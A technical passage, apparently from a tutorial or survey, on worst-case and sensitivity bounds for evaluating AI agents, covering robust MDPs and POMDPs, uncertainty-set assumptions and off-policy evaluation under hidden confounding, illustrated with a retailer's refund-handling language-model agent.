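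The ranking in the table depends on the sizes and distances chosen, so it doesn't show that Wasserstein sets are generally more cautious. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) gives formulas for the worst case in contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets, so the calculation is rarely the obstacle. The evaluator still has to justify the kind of set and its size with real-world data.

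### Errors that share a cause

Rectangularity makes the step-by-step calculation possible because the worst case can be chosen separately at each step. But the resulting worst case can combine errors that would not occur together in any single real environment.

For example, suppose real customers may be terser than the simulated ones, but the retailer does not know by how much. Terse customers often leave out details, so the agent finds the right order less often. But they also rarely change their minds, so once the agent has found the order, it completes the refund more often. With the most talkative customers, the agent finds the order with probability 0.98 and then completes the refund with probability 0.88. With the tersest, these probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98. The chance of completing both stages is about 0.86 in either case, and slightly higher in between. A rectangular set also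 includes an environment where customers are terse in the first stage and talkative in the second, which lowers the chance to 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. The retailer would therefore reject an agent that meets its 80% requirement in every environment that could actually occur.

The rectangular calculation overstates the possible loss when a shared cause helps at one point and hurts at another, or when the number of faults is limited. It would be exact if terseness made both stages harder, because the worst case for each would occur in the same environment. Suppose a software update has broken at most one of ten refund tools, and each case needs one of the ten, all equally often. The agent loses at most a tenth of its successes, so its score is at least 0.81. A rectangular set lets the broken tool change from case to case, so in the worst case it is always the one needed. The robust value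 is therefore 0, and the bound is vacuous.

Rectangularity also lets nature change its choice over time. If the evaluator knows only that the payment service fails between 0% and 2% of the time, nature can use 0% for most of a case and 2% when a failure would do the most damage. Iyengar calls this a dynamic adversary, while a static adversary must keep one failure rate throughout. He proves that the two do equal damage when the task has no fixed end, later rewards count for less, and the agent's action depends only on the current state. This result does not apply to a language-model agent handling refunds, because the agent acts on the whole transcript and a case ends after 20 steps. The dynamic calculation still gives a valid bound, though it may be larger than necessary.

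Under a weaker version of the condition, called s-rectangularity, the worst-case errors for all the actions in a state are fixed together, before the agent's action is known. Suppose the agent searches by order number half the time and by email address otherwise. At most one of these searches is broken, and using it lowers the success rate by 10 points. Under the stricter condition, the worst case is that whichever search the agent uses is broken, so the loss is 10 points. Under s-rectangularity, the broken search is fixed in advance and the agent uses it only half the time, so the average loss is 5 points. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) found in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* that their guarantees for finding a good policy need more data under the weaker condition.

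Ideally, the evaluator would drop rectangularity and use only the environments that could really occur. When there are few of them, as with the ten refund tools, the evaluator can score the agent in each one. But an update that might have broken any 10 of 100 tools creates about 17 trillion possible environments. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that calculating the robust value is NP-hard for general sets, even when the policy is fixed. Nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large problem of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

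If an evaluator runs the usual recursion on a set that isn't s-rectangular, the result is the robust value for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) describes the resulting policies as over-conservative. For an evaluator, this error is safer than the opposite one because it can only lower the agent's score. Searching directly for a bad environment is riskier, because a search that stops early gives a score above the true minimum. Such a search can show that an agent is unsafe to release, but the lowest score it finds isn't a lower bound on the agent's performance across the set.

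### Replacing something that already works

The retailer already handles refunds, perhaps with human staff or an older agent, so it may care less about the new agent's absolute score than about whether the agent would do worse than the current arrangement. Chow and colleagues call a policy safe if its expected score in the real environment is at least as high as that of a baseline, normally the policy now in use. One of their methods finds the policy with the highest robust value, adopts it if that value exceeds the baseline's known score, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Suppose the retailer's logs record a success rate of 82% for its staff. A new agent with a robust value of 0.865 passes the test, while one with a robust value of 0.74 fails even if it would have done better than the staff.

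When the baseline's real score is uncertain too, a common test compares the new agent's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, object that the two cases may come from different environments. For example, suppose the payment service will be either reliable or unreliable next month:

| | Reliable service | Unreliable service |
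|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Old agent | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The common test compares 0.78 with 0.84 and rejects the new agent, although the new agent is better by at least 4 points whichever service the retailer gets. The old agent would fail the same test against itself, because 0.74 is less than 0.84. Petrik and colleagues instead subtract the old agent's score from the new agent's in each environment and take the smallest difference, which here is 0.04.

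They also show that a mixture of options can be safer than any one of them. In their example, one option beats the baseline by 1 in the first possible environment and matches it in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an average improvement of 1/2. A retailer might likewise be able to guarantee more by splitting its cases between two agents than by choosing one.

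However, the smallest difference is NP-hard to calculate even for a rectangular set, because both agents must face the same environment and the worst case can no longer be found separately for each step. The problem becomes easy if the evaluator knows exactly how the environment responds to the baseline's actions, and Petrik and colleagues assume this knowledge to build an approximate method. In their experiments, the method did significantly better than the standard ones when the model was uncertain. They defend the assumption by arguing that the baseline usually generated the data, and that errors often affect both policies alike. The first argument is reasonable when the baseline is an old agent with long records, but weaker when it is human staff who relied on photographs that the logs do not contain.

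### Guarantees from a sample of environments

An evaluator who has seen the agent work in many environments can avoid specifying a worst case. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker give the example of a drone in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. Wind strength and direction change from day to day, so each day is a separate decision process, and nobody knows how likely each kind of day is. They train the drone's policy on some days and check it on others. For each checking day, they use recorded flights to find a range for every transition probability, then calculate the policy's worst score within those ranges. The resulting guarantee has the form "with confidence 99%, the chance that a new day gives a score below 0.8 is at most 5%".

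Suppose a supplier knows the refund agent's exact score at each of 59 shops chosen at random. If the lowest score is 0.81, the supplier can be 95% confident that the agent would score below 0.81 at no more than 5% of such shops, because the chance of missing the worst 5% of shops 59 times in a row is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. In practice the supplier would know each score only approximately, and the main theoretical result of Schnitzer and colleagues extends this kind of argument to scores with margins of error. Their method also lets the evaluator discard a few of the worst environments, which raises the guaranteed score but increases the risk that the agent will fall below it.

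These guarantees hold when errors share a cause, because each sampled environment has its own combination of errors. Unlike worst-case bounds, they do not limit how badly the agent does in the remaining 5% of environments. They also assume that the next environment comes from the same distribution as the sample. If the 59 shops are settings of one simulator, the guarantee covers a sixtieth setting but not a real shop.

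### Continuous states, unending tasks and free text

Most of these methods assume a list of states short enough to go through one by one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers states described by real numbers, such as a drone's position and velocity. The evaluator supplies a few simulators, for example with low, normal and peak demand in a warehouse, and nature may mix them in any permitted proportions at each state. The method needs only samples from the simulators, and its memory use does not depend on the number of states. Common earlier methods approximate the value function with a formula and update it repeatedly, but their estimates can diverge in the robust setting. Without the restrictive assumptions that earlier guarantees needed, the new method converges to within an error that depends on how well the formula can represent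 the true values.

Xu and colleagues study tasks that never end, where the score is the average reward per step. Discounting normally makes the recursion converge. They prove that, without discounting, the differences between the values of states still converge. The number of simulator samples required grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. But the proof assumes that, in every environment in the set, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so the result doesn't cover permanent damage, such as a payment connection that drops and never recovers.

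Mixing simulators is an appealing way to test a language-model agent because it is easy to prompt one model to play a cooperative customer, another a terse one and a third a hostile one. If real customers were a mixture of these three types, each keeping to type throughout a case, the deployed score would be at least the lowest of the three sandbox scores. Allowing a customer's type to change between messages covers more possibilities and may give a lower bound. Both bounds depend on real customers writing as some mixture of the three models would, which is a much stronger assumption than that the three models cover the main kinds of customer.

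The other obstacles arise because the refund agent works with text. The method of Li, Hu and colleagues requires numerical states and a finite set of actions, but the agent's state is a transcript and it can write any message. Methods that go through every state are infeasible, because even ten possible replies at each of 20 steps give 10^20 complete sequences of replies. Panaganti and Kalathil's guarantee for finding a good policy requires a number of simulator samples that grows with the square of the number of states.

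A further problem is that if nature may send any text as the next reply, it can send the most damaging message anyone could write, such as a forged instruction from the shop's manager to close the case without a refund. For many agents, some such message probably makes failure nearly certain, so the robust value falls back towards 0.74 even if ordinary customers would never write that message. To get back to 0.865, the evaluator has to restrict which messages nature may send and then argue that real customers stay within that restriction.

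A retailer could simplify the calculation by sorting transcripts into a dozen states, such as "order found" and "refund issued". But the set of environments then has to allow for differences between transcripts with the same label. After "refund issued", one customer says thank you and another writes that the bank has received nothing. If the second kind is more common in live cases than in the sandbox, the simulator's error in that state may be far larger than 0.01, even though it would reply accurately to each individual transcript.

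## Robust models when the agent cannot see the environment's full state

Two refund cases can both be labeled "refund issued" even though the money has reached the bank in only one. The agent cannot tell the cases apart until the customers write, but the evaluator can model the difference as a hidden state. A robust partially observable Markov decision process, or robust POMDP, has such hidden states and leaves some of its probabilities uncertain. The recursion over transcripts already covers hidden facts, but there are far too many transcripts to go through. Hidden states let the evaluator trace many replies to one cause and often work with a much shorter list of situations.

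### Beliefs, controllers and the worst value

In a robust POMDP, the evaluator knows only that the transition rule T(s′ | s, a) and the observation rule Z(o | a, s′) belong to an uncertainty set. In a timeline of the field, Suilen traces the first definition of a robust POMDP to a 2015 paper by Osogami.

Suppose the refund agent sends a payment and then asks the customer whether it arrived. The agent cannot see the bank account, and the evaluator knows only a range for each probability.

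| | Sandbox | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment arrives | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| The customer reports an arrived payment correctly | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The customer reports a lost payment correctly | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has seen and done. Bayes' rule updates it after each observation. With the sandbox probabilities, the belief that the payment is lost starts at 0.10. If the customer reports that nothing has arrived, it rises to 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.027), or about 0.76. In an ordinary POMDP, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards, so planners can use beliefs in place of transcripts. A robust POMDP has no single correct belief, because the real probabilities can lie anywhere within their ranges. After the same report from the customer, the belief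 could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.94.

This ambiguity is a serious problem for someone designing an agent but less so for an evaluator, whose agent is already fixed. Even if the agent acts on a wrong belief or on none at all, the evaluator needs to know only what the agent does after each history, which is easiest to work out if the agent has a small memory.

A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite set of memory nodes. Each node has an action, or a probability for each action, and a rule selects the next node from the current node and the latest observation. In the example, the agent starts at node 1 and asks the customer whether the payment arrived. If the reply is "arrived", the agent moves to node 2 and closes the case. If it is "not arrived", the agent moves to node 3 and sends the money again.

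To evaluate a controller, the evaluator pairs each hidden state s with each memory node n. If node n takes action α(n), the probability of moving from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) is

T(s′ | s, α(n)) × the sum of Z(o | α(n), s′) over all observations o that lead from node n to node n′.

The pairs form a Markov chain, which is a decision process with no choice of actions. If T and Z are uncertain, the result is a robust Markov chain, and the evaluator can find its worst value by running the earlier backward recursion on pairs instead of transcripts.

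The agent scores 1 if it closes a case whose payment arrived or resends a payment that was lost, and 0 otherwise. We assume that a second payment always arrives. In the worst case, customers misreport as often as the ranges permit, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 when the first payment arrived and 0.80 when it was lost. Because the agent does worse when payments are lost, the worst case also has the highest probability of loss in the ranges, 0.15. The robust value is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80, or about 0.93, compared with 0.96 in the sandbox. The sandbox therefore overstates performance by at most about 0.03 for any deployment within the ranges.

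The algorithm in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) trains a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of real numbers, then extracts a finite-state controller from it and calculates the controller's worst-case score. It extracts a controller because an evaluator can calculate a controller's expected score exactly from the model, but can only estimate a network's score by running simulations.

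### Fixed environments and changing ones

In the payment example, each uncertain probability matters only once per case. In longer tasks the agent may meet the same uncertain probability repeatedly, and the evaluator has to decide whether nature must keep its first choice. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, call this requirement stickiness. In their example, a delivery drone has a dented blade that makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature's choice should stick for the whole flight. Wind changes along the way, so nature should be free to choose again at each step. Partial stickiness covers cases in between, such as a town that moves its drone detectors around for a while and then leaves them in place.

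The robust value can depend entirely on whether nature may change its choice during an episode. Suppose there are two payment routes, A and B, and exactly one is open at any moment. The agent cannot see which, so it tries A, then B if A fails. It needs one success. If nature must keep the same route open for the whole episode, the agent always succeeds and its robust value is 1. If nature may switch, it closes A during the first attempt and B during the second, so the agent always fails and its robust value is 0.

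The agent succeeds in the fixed environment because it can infer from A's failure that B is open. If nature may switch without limit, this information is useless. Under the non-sticky assumption, the agent therefore gets no credit for much of what makes a language-model agent useful, such as reading an error message and trying another tool.

The evaluator can often reach a reasonable compromise by treating the open route as a hidden state and limiting how often it changes. If the route changes between the two attempts with probability at most 0.02, the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.98, whichever route is open first and however the probability of change varies within that limit. The evaluator then needs evidence that this probability is at most 0.02, which is a weaker claim than that routes never change.

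Iyengar's result that a fixed environment can do as much damage as a changing one in fully visible MDPs depends on the agent reacting only to the present state. Such an agent behaves the same way each time it visits a state, so an environment that changes between visits can do no more damage than a fixed one. Bovy and colleagues prove that this result does not carry over to robust POMDPs, where agents generally need memory. In their small rectangular counterexample, the same policy guarantees an expected reward of 66⅔ against a fixed environment and 65½ against a changing one. The difference here is less than 2%, so the amount by which the more cautious assumption lowers the guaranteed reward varies enormously from task to task.

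They also show that the agent's worst-case reward depends on whether nature moves before or after the agent. In a one-step example, action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p and action b gives 300 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sets p after seeing the action, it can limit any agent to an average of 30. If nature must set p first, an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 150. Language-model agents usually sample their actions at random, so an evaluator may get a much lower bound by letting nature see each sampled action before it moves.

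Published methods do not always make these choices explicit. Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier papers and find that the algorithms in four of them let nature change the environment at every step after observing the agent's action. The other two fix the environment in advance. One of the four defines its problem with a single fixed model but solves the changing version. An evaluator who borrows a solver therefore has to check which problem it solves.

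### Searching for the worst environment

Once the agent's policy is fixed, only nature still makes decisions. In *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) therefore turn the evaluation into an equivalent MDP in which nature is the decision-maker and the agent's policy is part of its environment. Standard methods can solve this MDP.

They also warn that some robust POMDPs are poor tests of such methods, because a developer can find the agent's best policy by considering only a limited class of opponents. A method that searches only that class will look better on these problems than it should. They built three benchmarks that require considering a more capable opponent, and their experiments confirmed that methods which assume a naive one cannot solve them. They report that their own evaluation method was accurate. They also adapt two upper bounds from ordinary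 POMDPs, which developers can use to estimate how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. These bounds limit how well an agent could do, but they don't limit how badly the current one might do.

A naive nature is as dangerous for a release decision as a search that stops too early, because both lead to overestimates of the robust value.

When the agent is a finite-state controller, the evaluator does not need to model a nature that remembers the entire history, which would take a lot of computation. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proves this for errors in the observation rule. Nature can do as much damage when its choices depend only on the hidden state, the agent's memory node and, if the task has a fixed end, the number of steps left. The memory node determines how the agent will behave from then on, and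 the hidden state determines how the environment will respond, so earlier details cannot affect the remaining score.

### Large collections of fixed environments

A fixed environment is often more realistic but harder to handle, because nature's choice at one step restricts its choices at all the others. The definition, at least, is simple if the evaluator can list the possible environments. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite collection of POMDPs with the same actions and observations, one of which is the real environment. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) defines the robust value as the policy's lowest score across the collection. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of model and suggests it arises when several experts disagree about how to describe a problem.

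In one example from Galesloot and colleagues, an agent must cross a grid to an exit while a wind sometimes blows it south. An obstacle stands in one of three places. The agent can't see its own position, only whether its current row contains an obstacle. A controller designed for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in at least one of the other positions. Their algorithm finds a controller with two memory nodes that infers the obstacle's position from past observations. Its worst score across the three obstacle positions corresponds to a collision probability of at most 2%.

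Scoring a policy separately in every environment soon becomes too slow. But the environments usually share most of their transitions, since moving an obstacle affects only the steps next to it. The team merges the shared transitions into a single model, and the verification tool PAYNT finds the worst environment without checking each one. Each of their six benchmarks contains between 81 and about 131,000 environments, with between 86 and about 13,000 states per environment. The benchmark with the most environments has only 737 states per environment, while the one with about 13,000 states has 1,600 environments.

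Testing only a handful of variants can make an agent's worst case look better than it is. On an obstacle benchmark with about 12,000 environments, a policy trained on ten of them had a worst score of −149 on those ten but −220 on the full collection. A policy trained on the full collection did somewhat better there, with a worst score of −206.

For the retailer, the number of possible environments depends on how many tools may have broken at once. If an update broke two of 100 refund tools, there are 4,950 possible environments. If it broke three, there are 161,700, slightly more than in the largest benchmark. A method that can handle that many still requires the broken tools to be similar enough that most of the calculation can be shared, and it guarantees nothing if a fourth tool is broken.

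### How much observation error a policy can tolerate

So far the evaluator has had to supply the uncertainty set. Kraske and colleagues point out that people often cannot say how inaccurate a camera's calibration might be, although they can say what score they would accept. They therefore reverse the problem and calculate how far the observation rule may drift before the policy's value falls by more than a chosen amount Δ. Writing Z₀ for the original observation rule and V(Z) for the policy's value under rule Z, they look for the largest δ such that

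V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ for every Z′ that changes each observation's probability by at most δ.

They illustrate this with a rover that must choose between a short, sandy corridor and a longer, safe route. The rover can cross the sand if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Otherwise, it gets stuck. It measures grain size and then texture, but either reading may be wrong.

Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the corridor is impassable, and each reading is correct 90% of the time. If exactly one reading is wrong, the rover enters the corridor and fails. If both are wrong, the errors cancel out. The probability of exactly one error is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the rover succeeds 82% of the time. Its operators require a success rate of at least 75%. They trust the size sensor, but the accuracy of the texture sensor may drift by up to δ.

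In the sticky version, the texture sensor has the same error rate whatever the size reading was. A higher error rate hurts the rover after a correct size reading but helps it after a wrong one. In the worst case the success rate is 0.82 − 0.8δ, so the rover can tolerate a drift of 0.0875. In the non-sticky version, texture errors may become more common after a correct size reading and rarer after a wrong one. The worst-case success rate is then 0.82 − δ, and the tolerable drift falls to 0.07.

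Larger problems have no simple formula for the worst value, but it can never rise as δ grows, because the set for a larger δ contains every observation rule in the set for a smaller one. The algorithm can therefore use bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that must contain the answer. For the non-sticky rover, it would start with the interval from 0 to 1 and try 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which are all too large. It would then find that 0.0625 is acceptable and continue between 0.0625 and 0.125. Reaching the precision of 10⁻⁷ used in the experiments takes 24 halvings, and for each one the algorithm has to calculate the worst value for the δ it is trying.

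The two versions differ in how hard that inner calculation is. In the non-sticky version, nature chooses separately for each pair of hidden state and memory node, so the running time grows only polynomially with the number of pairs. In the sticky version, all nodes that take the same action must share the same observation probabilities, so the choices depend on one another. Kraske and colleagues show that the running time is then at most exponential in the number of uncertain parameters, and that it cannot be polynomial unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

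The non-sticky answer is always safe to use because it gives nature more freedom, which can only increase the damage and so reduce the tolerable drift. An evaluator can calculate it first and use the sticky version only if the result is too small to be useful. The team's largest test combined 16,385 hidden states with a 47-node controller. The algorithm built a chain of about 1.5 million states and took about 31 minutes on a desktop computer.

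Their results for standard test problems show how much tolerance for drift can vary. In the tiger problem, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and then tries to open the other. In the usual version, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. A drift of only 0.0031, to about 84.7%, reduces the policy's value by 5%, and a drift of 0.0469 reduces it by 85%. The policy is this fragile largely because the penalty for opening the wrong door is usually ten times the reward for opening the right one. A policy for RockSample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to choose which rocks to collect, can tolerate a drift of 0.1413 before losing 5% of its value, and no drift reduces its value by more than about 35%.

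In these tests, the more cautious assumption made almost no difference. When the team sampled fixed observation rules within the non-sticky limit, the worst sampled rule caused the same loss as the most damaging non-sticky choice. The route example shows that this does not always hold, but the test results suggest that the calculation requiring less compute is a sensible place to start.

The method assigns zero probability to observations that the original model treats as impossible. This restriction is important for the refund agent because, as with the Kullback-Leibler sets described earlier, it excludes timeouts if the sandbox tool never times out. The tolerable drift therefore measures how well the agent copes with changes in how often familiar observations occur, not its robustness in general.

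### What a language-model agent would require

A language-model agent with a fixed maximum context is technically a finite-state controller, with one memory node for every transcript that fits. With ten possible replies at each step and two hidden states, the number of pairs of hidden state and memory node passes 1.5 million after six replies, even if the agent's own messages never vary. Two transcripts can share a node only if the agent would behave identically after both, whatever came next. Merging transcripts is therefore risky when the context is long, because the agent may act on a detail from any earlier message.

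The retailer could follow Galesloot and Suilen's team and extract a small controller, in this case one that imitates the language model. But the calculated worst-case value would apply to the controller, not to the language model. If their action probabilities differ by at most 0.005 after every history, the coupling argument from the simulation lemma adds as much as 1 − 0.995^20, or about 0.095, to the bound over 20 steps. This alone exceeds the 0.08 that the retailer can tolerate. Checking that the two agree on sandbox transcripts is not enough either, because the worst environment may produce transcripts that the sandbox did not.

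It may be more practical to build the agent as a controller from the start. The retailer could give the language model only a short record with fixed fields and the category of the latest reply, instead of the whole transcript. Six yes-or-no fields make 64 memory nodes, which with 1,000 hidden states gives 64,000 node-state pairs, well within what existing methods can handle. The agent would probably do worse in ordinary cases, because it could no longer use details that have no field. The program that categorises replies would also make mistakes, which the evaluator would have to include in the observation rule. If the model could still read the customer's own words, the 64 nodes would no longer describe its behaviour.

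A limit on drift is also hard to interpret unless messages are grouped into categories. Suppose the simulated customer chooses among 1,000 messages with equal probability. If each message's probability can change by at most δ = 0.001, nature can still double the probability of half of them and reduce the rest to almost zero, which gives a total variation distance of about 0.5. With two categories, the same δ limits the distance to 0.001.

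The refund agent's uncertainties also differ in how long they last. A renamed field in a tool stays renamed throughout a case, while a customer's patience may change after every message. The evaluator could list the possible tool configurations, calculate the non-sticky worst value for the customer's behaviour in each, and take the lowest result. The agent would then get credit for learning which tool works, without the evaluator assuming that customers are consistent. This requires the evaluator to list the hidden states and put defensible ranges on their probabilities. A retailer may be able to do that for its own tools but is unlikely to manage it for a customer's bank.

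## Bounds when the evaluator cannot see the deployment's hidden state

The earlier bounds stay valid when the deployment has hidden state, but to calculate them the evaluator must know how customers and banks respond when the agent takes an action. A retailer's refund logs record what followed when somebody else took the action, perhaps for reasons that nobody recorded. In that case, the retailer cannot calculate the bounds even from years of logs.

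### Logs from an agent that saw only what the logs contain

Suppose an earlier AI agent handled the refunds and the logs contain everything it read. Hidden facts, such as whether a customer's bank will accept a transfer, affected the outcomes but could influence the old agent's choices only through the transcript. Among cases with the same transcript so far, the mix of hidden facts is therefore the same whether the old agent approved or refused the refund. The outcomes of the logged approvals are then a fair guide to what will happen when the new agent approves a refund after the same transcript.

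An evaluator can then estimate the new agent's score by importance sampling, which reweights the logged episodes:

J(π_new) = E_logs[score × the product over steps t of π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t)].

If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take the actions in a logged episode, that episode counts twice. The environment's probabilities, including those of the hidden state, are the same for both agents, so they cancel out of this ratio. The formula works only if the old agent sometimes took each action that the new one would take.

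Hidden state can still mislead an evaluator who replaces transcripts with short labels. Suppose half of all banks accept a transfer and the other half always reject it. The old agent sends 100 payments, of which 50 fail, and retries 25 of the failed payments without success. Its success rate is therefore 50 in 125 attempts, or 40%. A simulator whose only label is "not yet paid" would predict that an agent making up to three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, but the true probability is 0.50. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, warns that many evaluation methods are biased in this way even on data from a randomised trial. Using the whole history, as importance sampling does, removes this bias.

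### Two deployments with the same logs

Logs from human staff are harder to use because the staff saw customers' photographs that are missing from the logs. Suppose the staff approved half of all refund requests, and 90% of those approvals ended well. A simulator fitted to these logs gives approvals a good ending 90% of the time, so it predicts a score of 0.90 for an agent that approves every request.

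If the staff learned nothing useful from the photographs, the refunds they refused would also have ended well 90% of the time, and the new agent would score 0.90 in deployment. But the staff may have refused claims whose photographs showed an undamaged item. If only 20% of those refunds would have ended well, the agent would score 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55.

Both deployments produce the same logs, in which half of the requests end in refusal and 90% of the rest end well. A million more cases would make those two percentages more precise but wouldn't show which deployment produced the logs. Any method that uses only the logs gives the same estimate for both deployments, so it must be wrong by at least 0.175 in one of them. Testing the simulator on logs held back from fitting doesn't help, because it matches them perfectly in both deployments, even though its real error after an approval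 in the second is a total variation distance of 0.35.

The deployed score is therefore not identified, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it. The evaluator can only derive a range. The refused refunds might all have ended badly or all have ended well, so the agent's score lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind for single decisions in 1990. They assume almost nothing, but *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that they are too wide to show whether one action is better than another.

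### Limiting how much the photographs could matter

To get a narrower range, the evaluator has to assume a limit on the confounding. The marginal sensitivity model limits how far the hidden fact can shift the odds of the logged action. For some Λ of at least 1, it assumes that

1/Λ ≤ (odds of approval given the text and the photograph) / (odds of approval given the text alone) ≤ Λ.

If Λ = 1, the photographs had no effect on approvals. The staff approved half of all requests, so the average odds of approval are 1 to 1. Λ = 2 then means that no photograph lowered the chance of approval below 1/3 or raised it above 2/3.

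The lower bound follows by counting refunds that end badly if approved. For each one that the staff approved, they refused at most Λ others like it. The approved ones are 10% of half the cases, or 5% of all cases, so the refused ones are at most 5% × Λ. An agent that approves everything therefore scores at least

1 − 0.05 − 0.05Λ = 0.95 − 0.05Λ.

The same reasoning applies to refunds that end well. Approved refunds of this kind make up 45% of all cases, and for each one the staff refused at least 1/Λ others like it. When Λ is 9 or more, this gives the higher bound, 0.45 + 0.45/Λ, which approaches 0.45 as Λ grows and the limit disappears.

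| Λ | Chance of approval, depending on the photograph | Lowest possible score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 17% to 83% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Ignoring sampling error, the retailer can guarantee its required 80% only if Λ is at most 3. Namkoong and colleagues use the term design sensitivity for the level of confounding at which a conclusion fails.

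For tasks with more than two outcomes, Bruns-Smith computes the bound with a small linear program. The program gives each logged outcome a weight between π + (1 − π)/Λ and π + (1 − π)Λ, where π is the overall probability of the logged action, and chooses weights that minimize the score while averaging 1. With π = 0.5 and Λ = 2, the weights lie between 0.75 and 1.5. In the worst case, bad endings rise from 10% to 15%, which again gives 0.85.

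He also shows that the evaluator can tighten the bound considerably by assuming a limit on how much the hidden fact affects outcomes. Suppose no photograph changes the odds that an approved refund ends well by more than a factor of 2. The logged odds are 9 to 1, so the odds for any photograph are at least 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.82. The agent then scores at least 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.82, or about 0.86, even if the staff relied completely on photographs. In two of his four test problems, this second limit guaranteed that the new policy beat the old one at every setting he tried. Without it, the guarantee failed at Λ = 6 in one problem and at values below 3 in the other three.

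### Several decisions, and hidden facts that last

Suppose a case now needs five approvals. The staff grant each one half the time, and each logged approval ends well with probability 0.98, so the fitted simulator predicts a score of 0.98^5, or about 0.90. If the staff look at a new, unrelated photograph each time, the evaluator can apply the one-decision bound at every step. At Λ = 2, the lowest possible probability that an approval ends well is 0.97, so the agent scores at least 0.97^5, or about 0.86. At Λ = 5, the bound is 0.94^5, or about 0.73. With no limit on Λ, it is 0.49^5, or about 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the single decision.

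This calculation is a robust MDP whose uncertainty set comes from the logs. For each visible state and action, the set contains every next-state distribution consistent with the logs and the limit, and the evaluator works backwards as before. Bruns-Smith's version is s-rectangular rather than fully rectangular because the errors for the two actions are linked, since the staff's probabilities of approving and refusing after the same photograph must sum to one.

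The method depends on his assumption that a new hidden fact is drawn at random at every step, independently of earlier ones. His example is a central bank responding to oil shocks. In medicine the assumption usually fails, because a patient's income or undiagnosed illness is the same at every visit. It also fails for refunds if staff make several decisions after seeing the same photograph.

An example from Namkoong and colleagues, adapted here to refunds, shows how much a hidden fact that persists throughout a case can bias an evaluation. Half of all customers are easy to satisfy, and their cases always succeed. The other cases always fail. Staff may telephone the customer at each of ten steps, which has no effect on the outcome. At each step, they call easy customers 59% of the time and the others 41% of the time. An agent that always calls will succeed in half of its cases. But among logged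 cases with a call at every step, easy customers outnumber the others by 32 to 1, so 97% succeeded. An evaluator who ignores the confounding would predict a success rate of 0.97, even with unlimited logs. The prediction would be 0.59 with one step and 0.999 with 20.

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that such evaluations are almost always unreliable when hidden facts can affect every decision, so they assume that confounding affects only one known decision. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, a doctor decides whether to give antibiotics, perhaps because of illnesses missing from the records. The medical team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues simulated such patients, with a true confounding level of 5, and compared starting antibiotics at once with waiting. Their bounds could show which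 policy was better up to a level of 5.6. A cruder method, which divides every positive score by the whole limit, could do so only up to 1.75.

The one-decision model would suit the retailer if its staff looked at the photograph only when approving the refund and followed a script afterwards. Someone would have to check this, since looking at the photograph again at even one later step would violate the assumption.

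Bruns-Smith compared the two approaches on problems where only the first decision was confounded. The table gives the new policy's score if there were no confounding, followed by the two lower bounds.

| Test problem | Score without confounding | Bound of Namkoong and colleagues | Bruns-Smith's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.519 | 0.044 | 0.254 |
| Graph | 0.701 | 0.028 | 0.399 |
| Gridworld | −0.359 | −2.391 | −0.411 |
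| Mountain car | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |

In the toy problem, the gap could be as large as 0.475 if the hidden fact can persist over time, but only 0.265 if it cannot. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods define the limit. When Bruns-Smith set both limits to the same value, the older method's bounds improved on the first two problems but remained unusable on the others. His bounds are much narrower because they rest on stronger assumptions, and they give no guarantee when the hidden fact persists.

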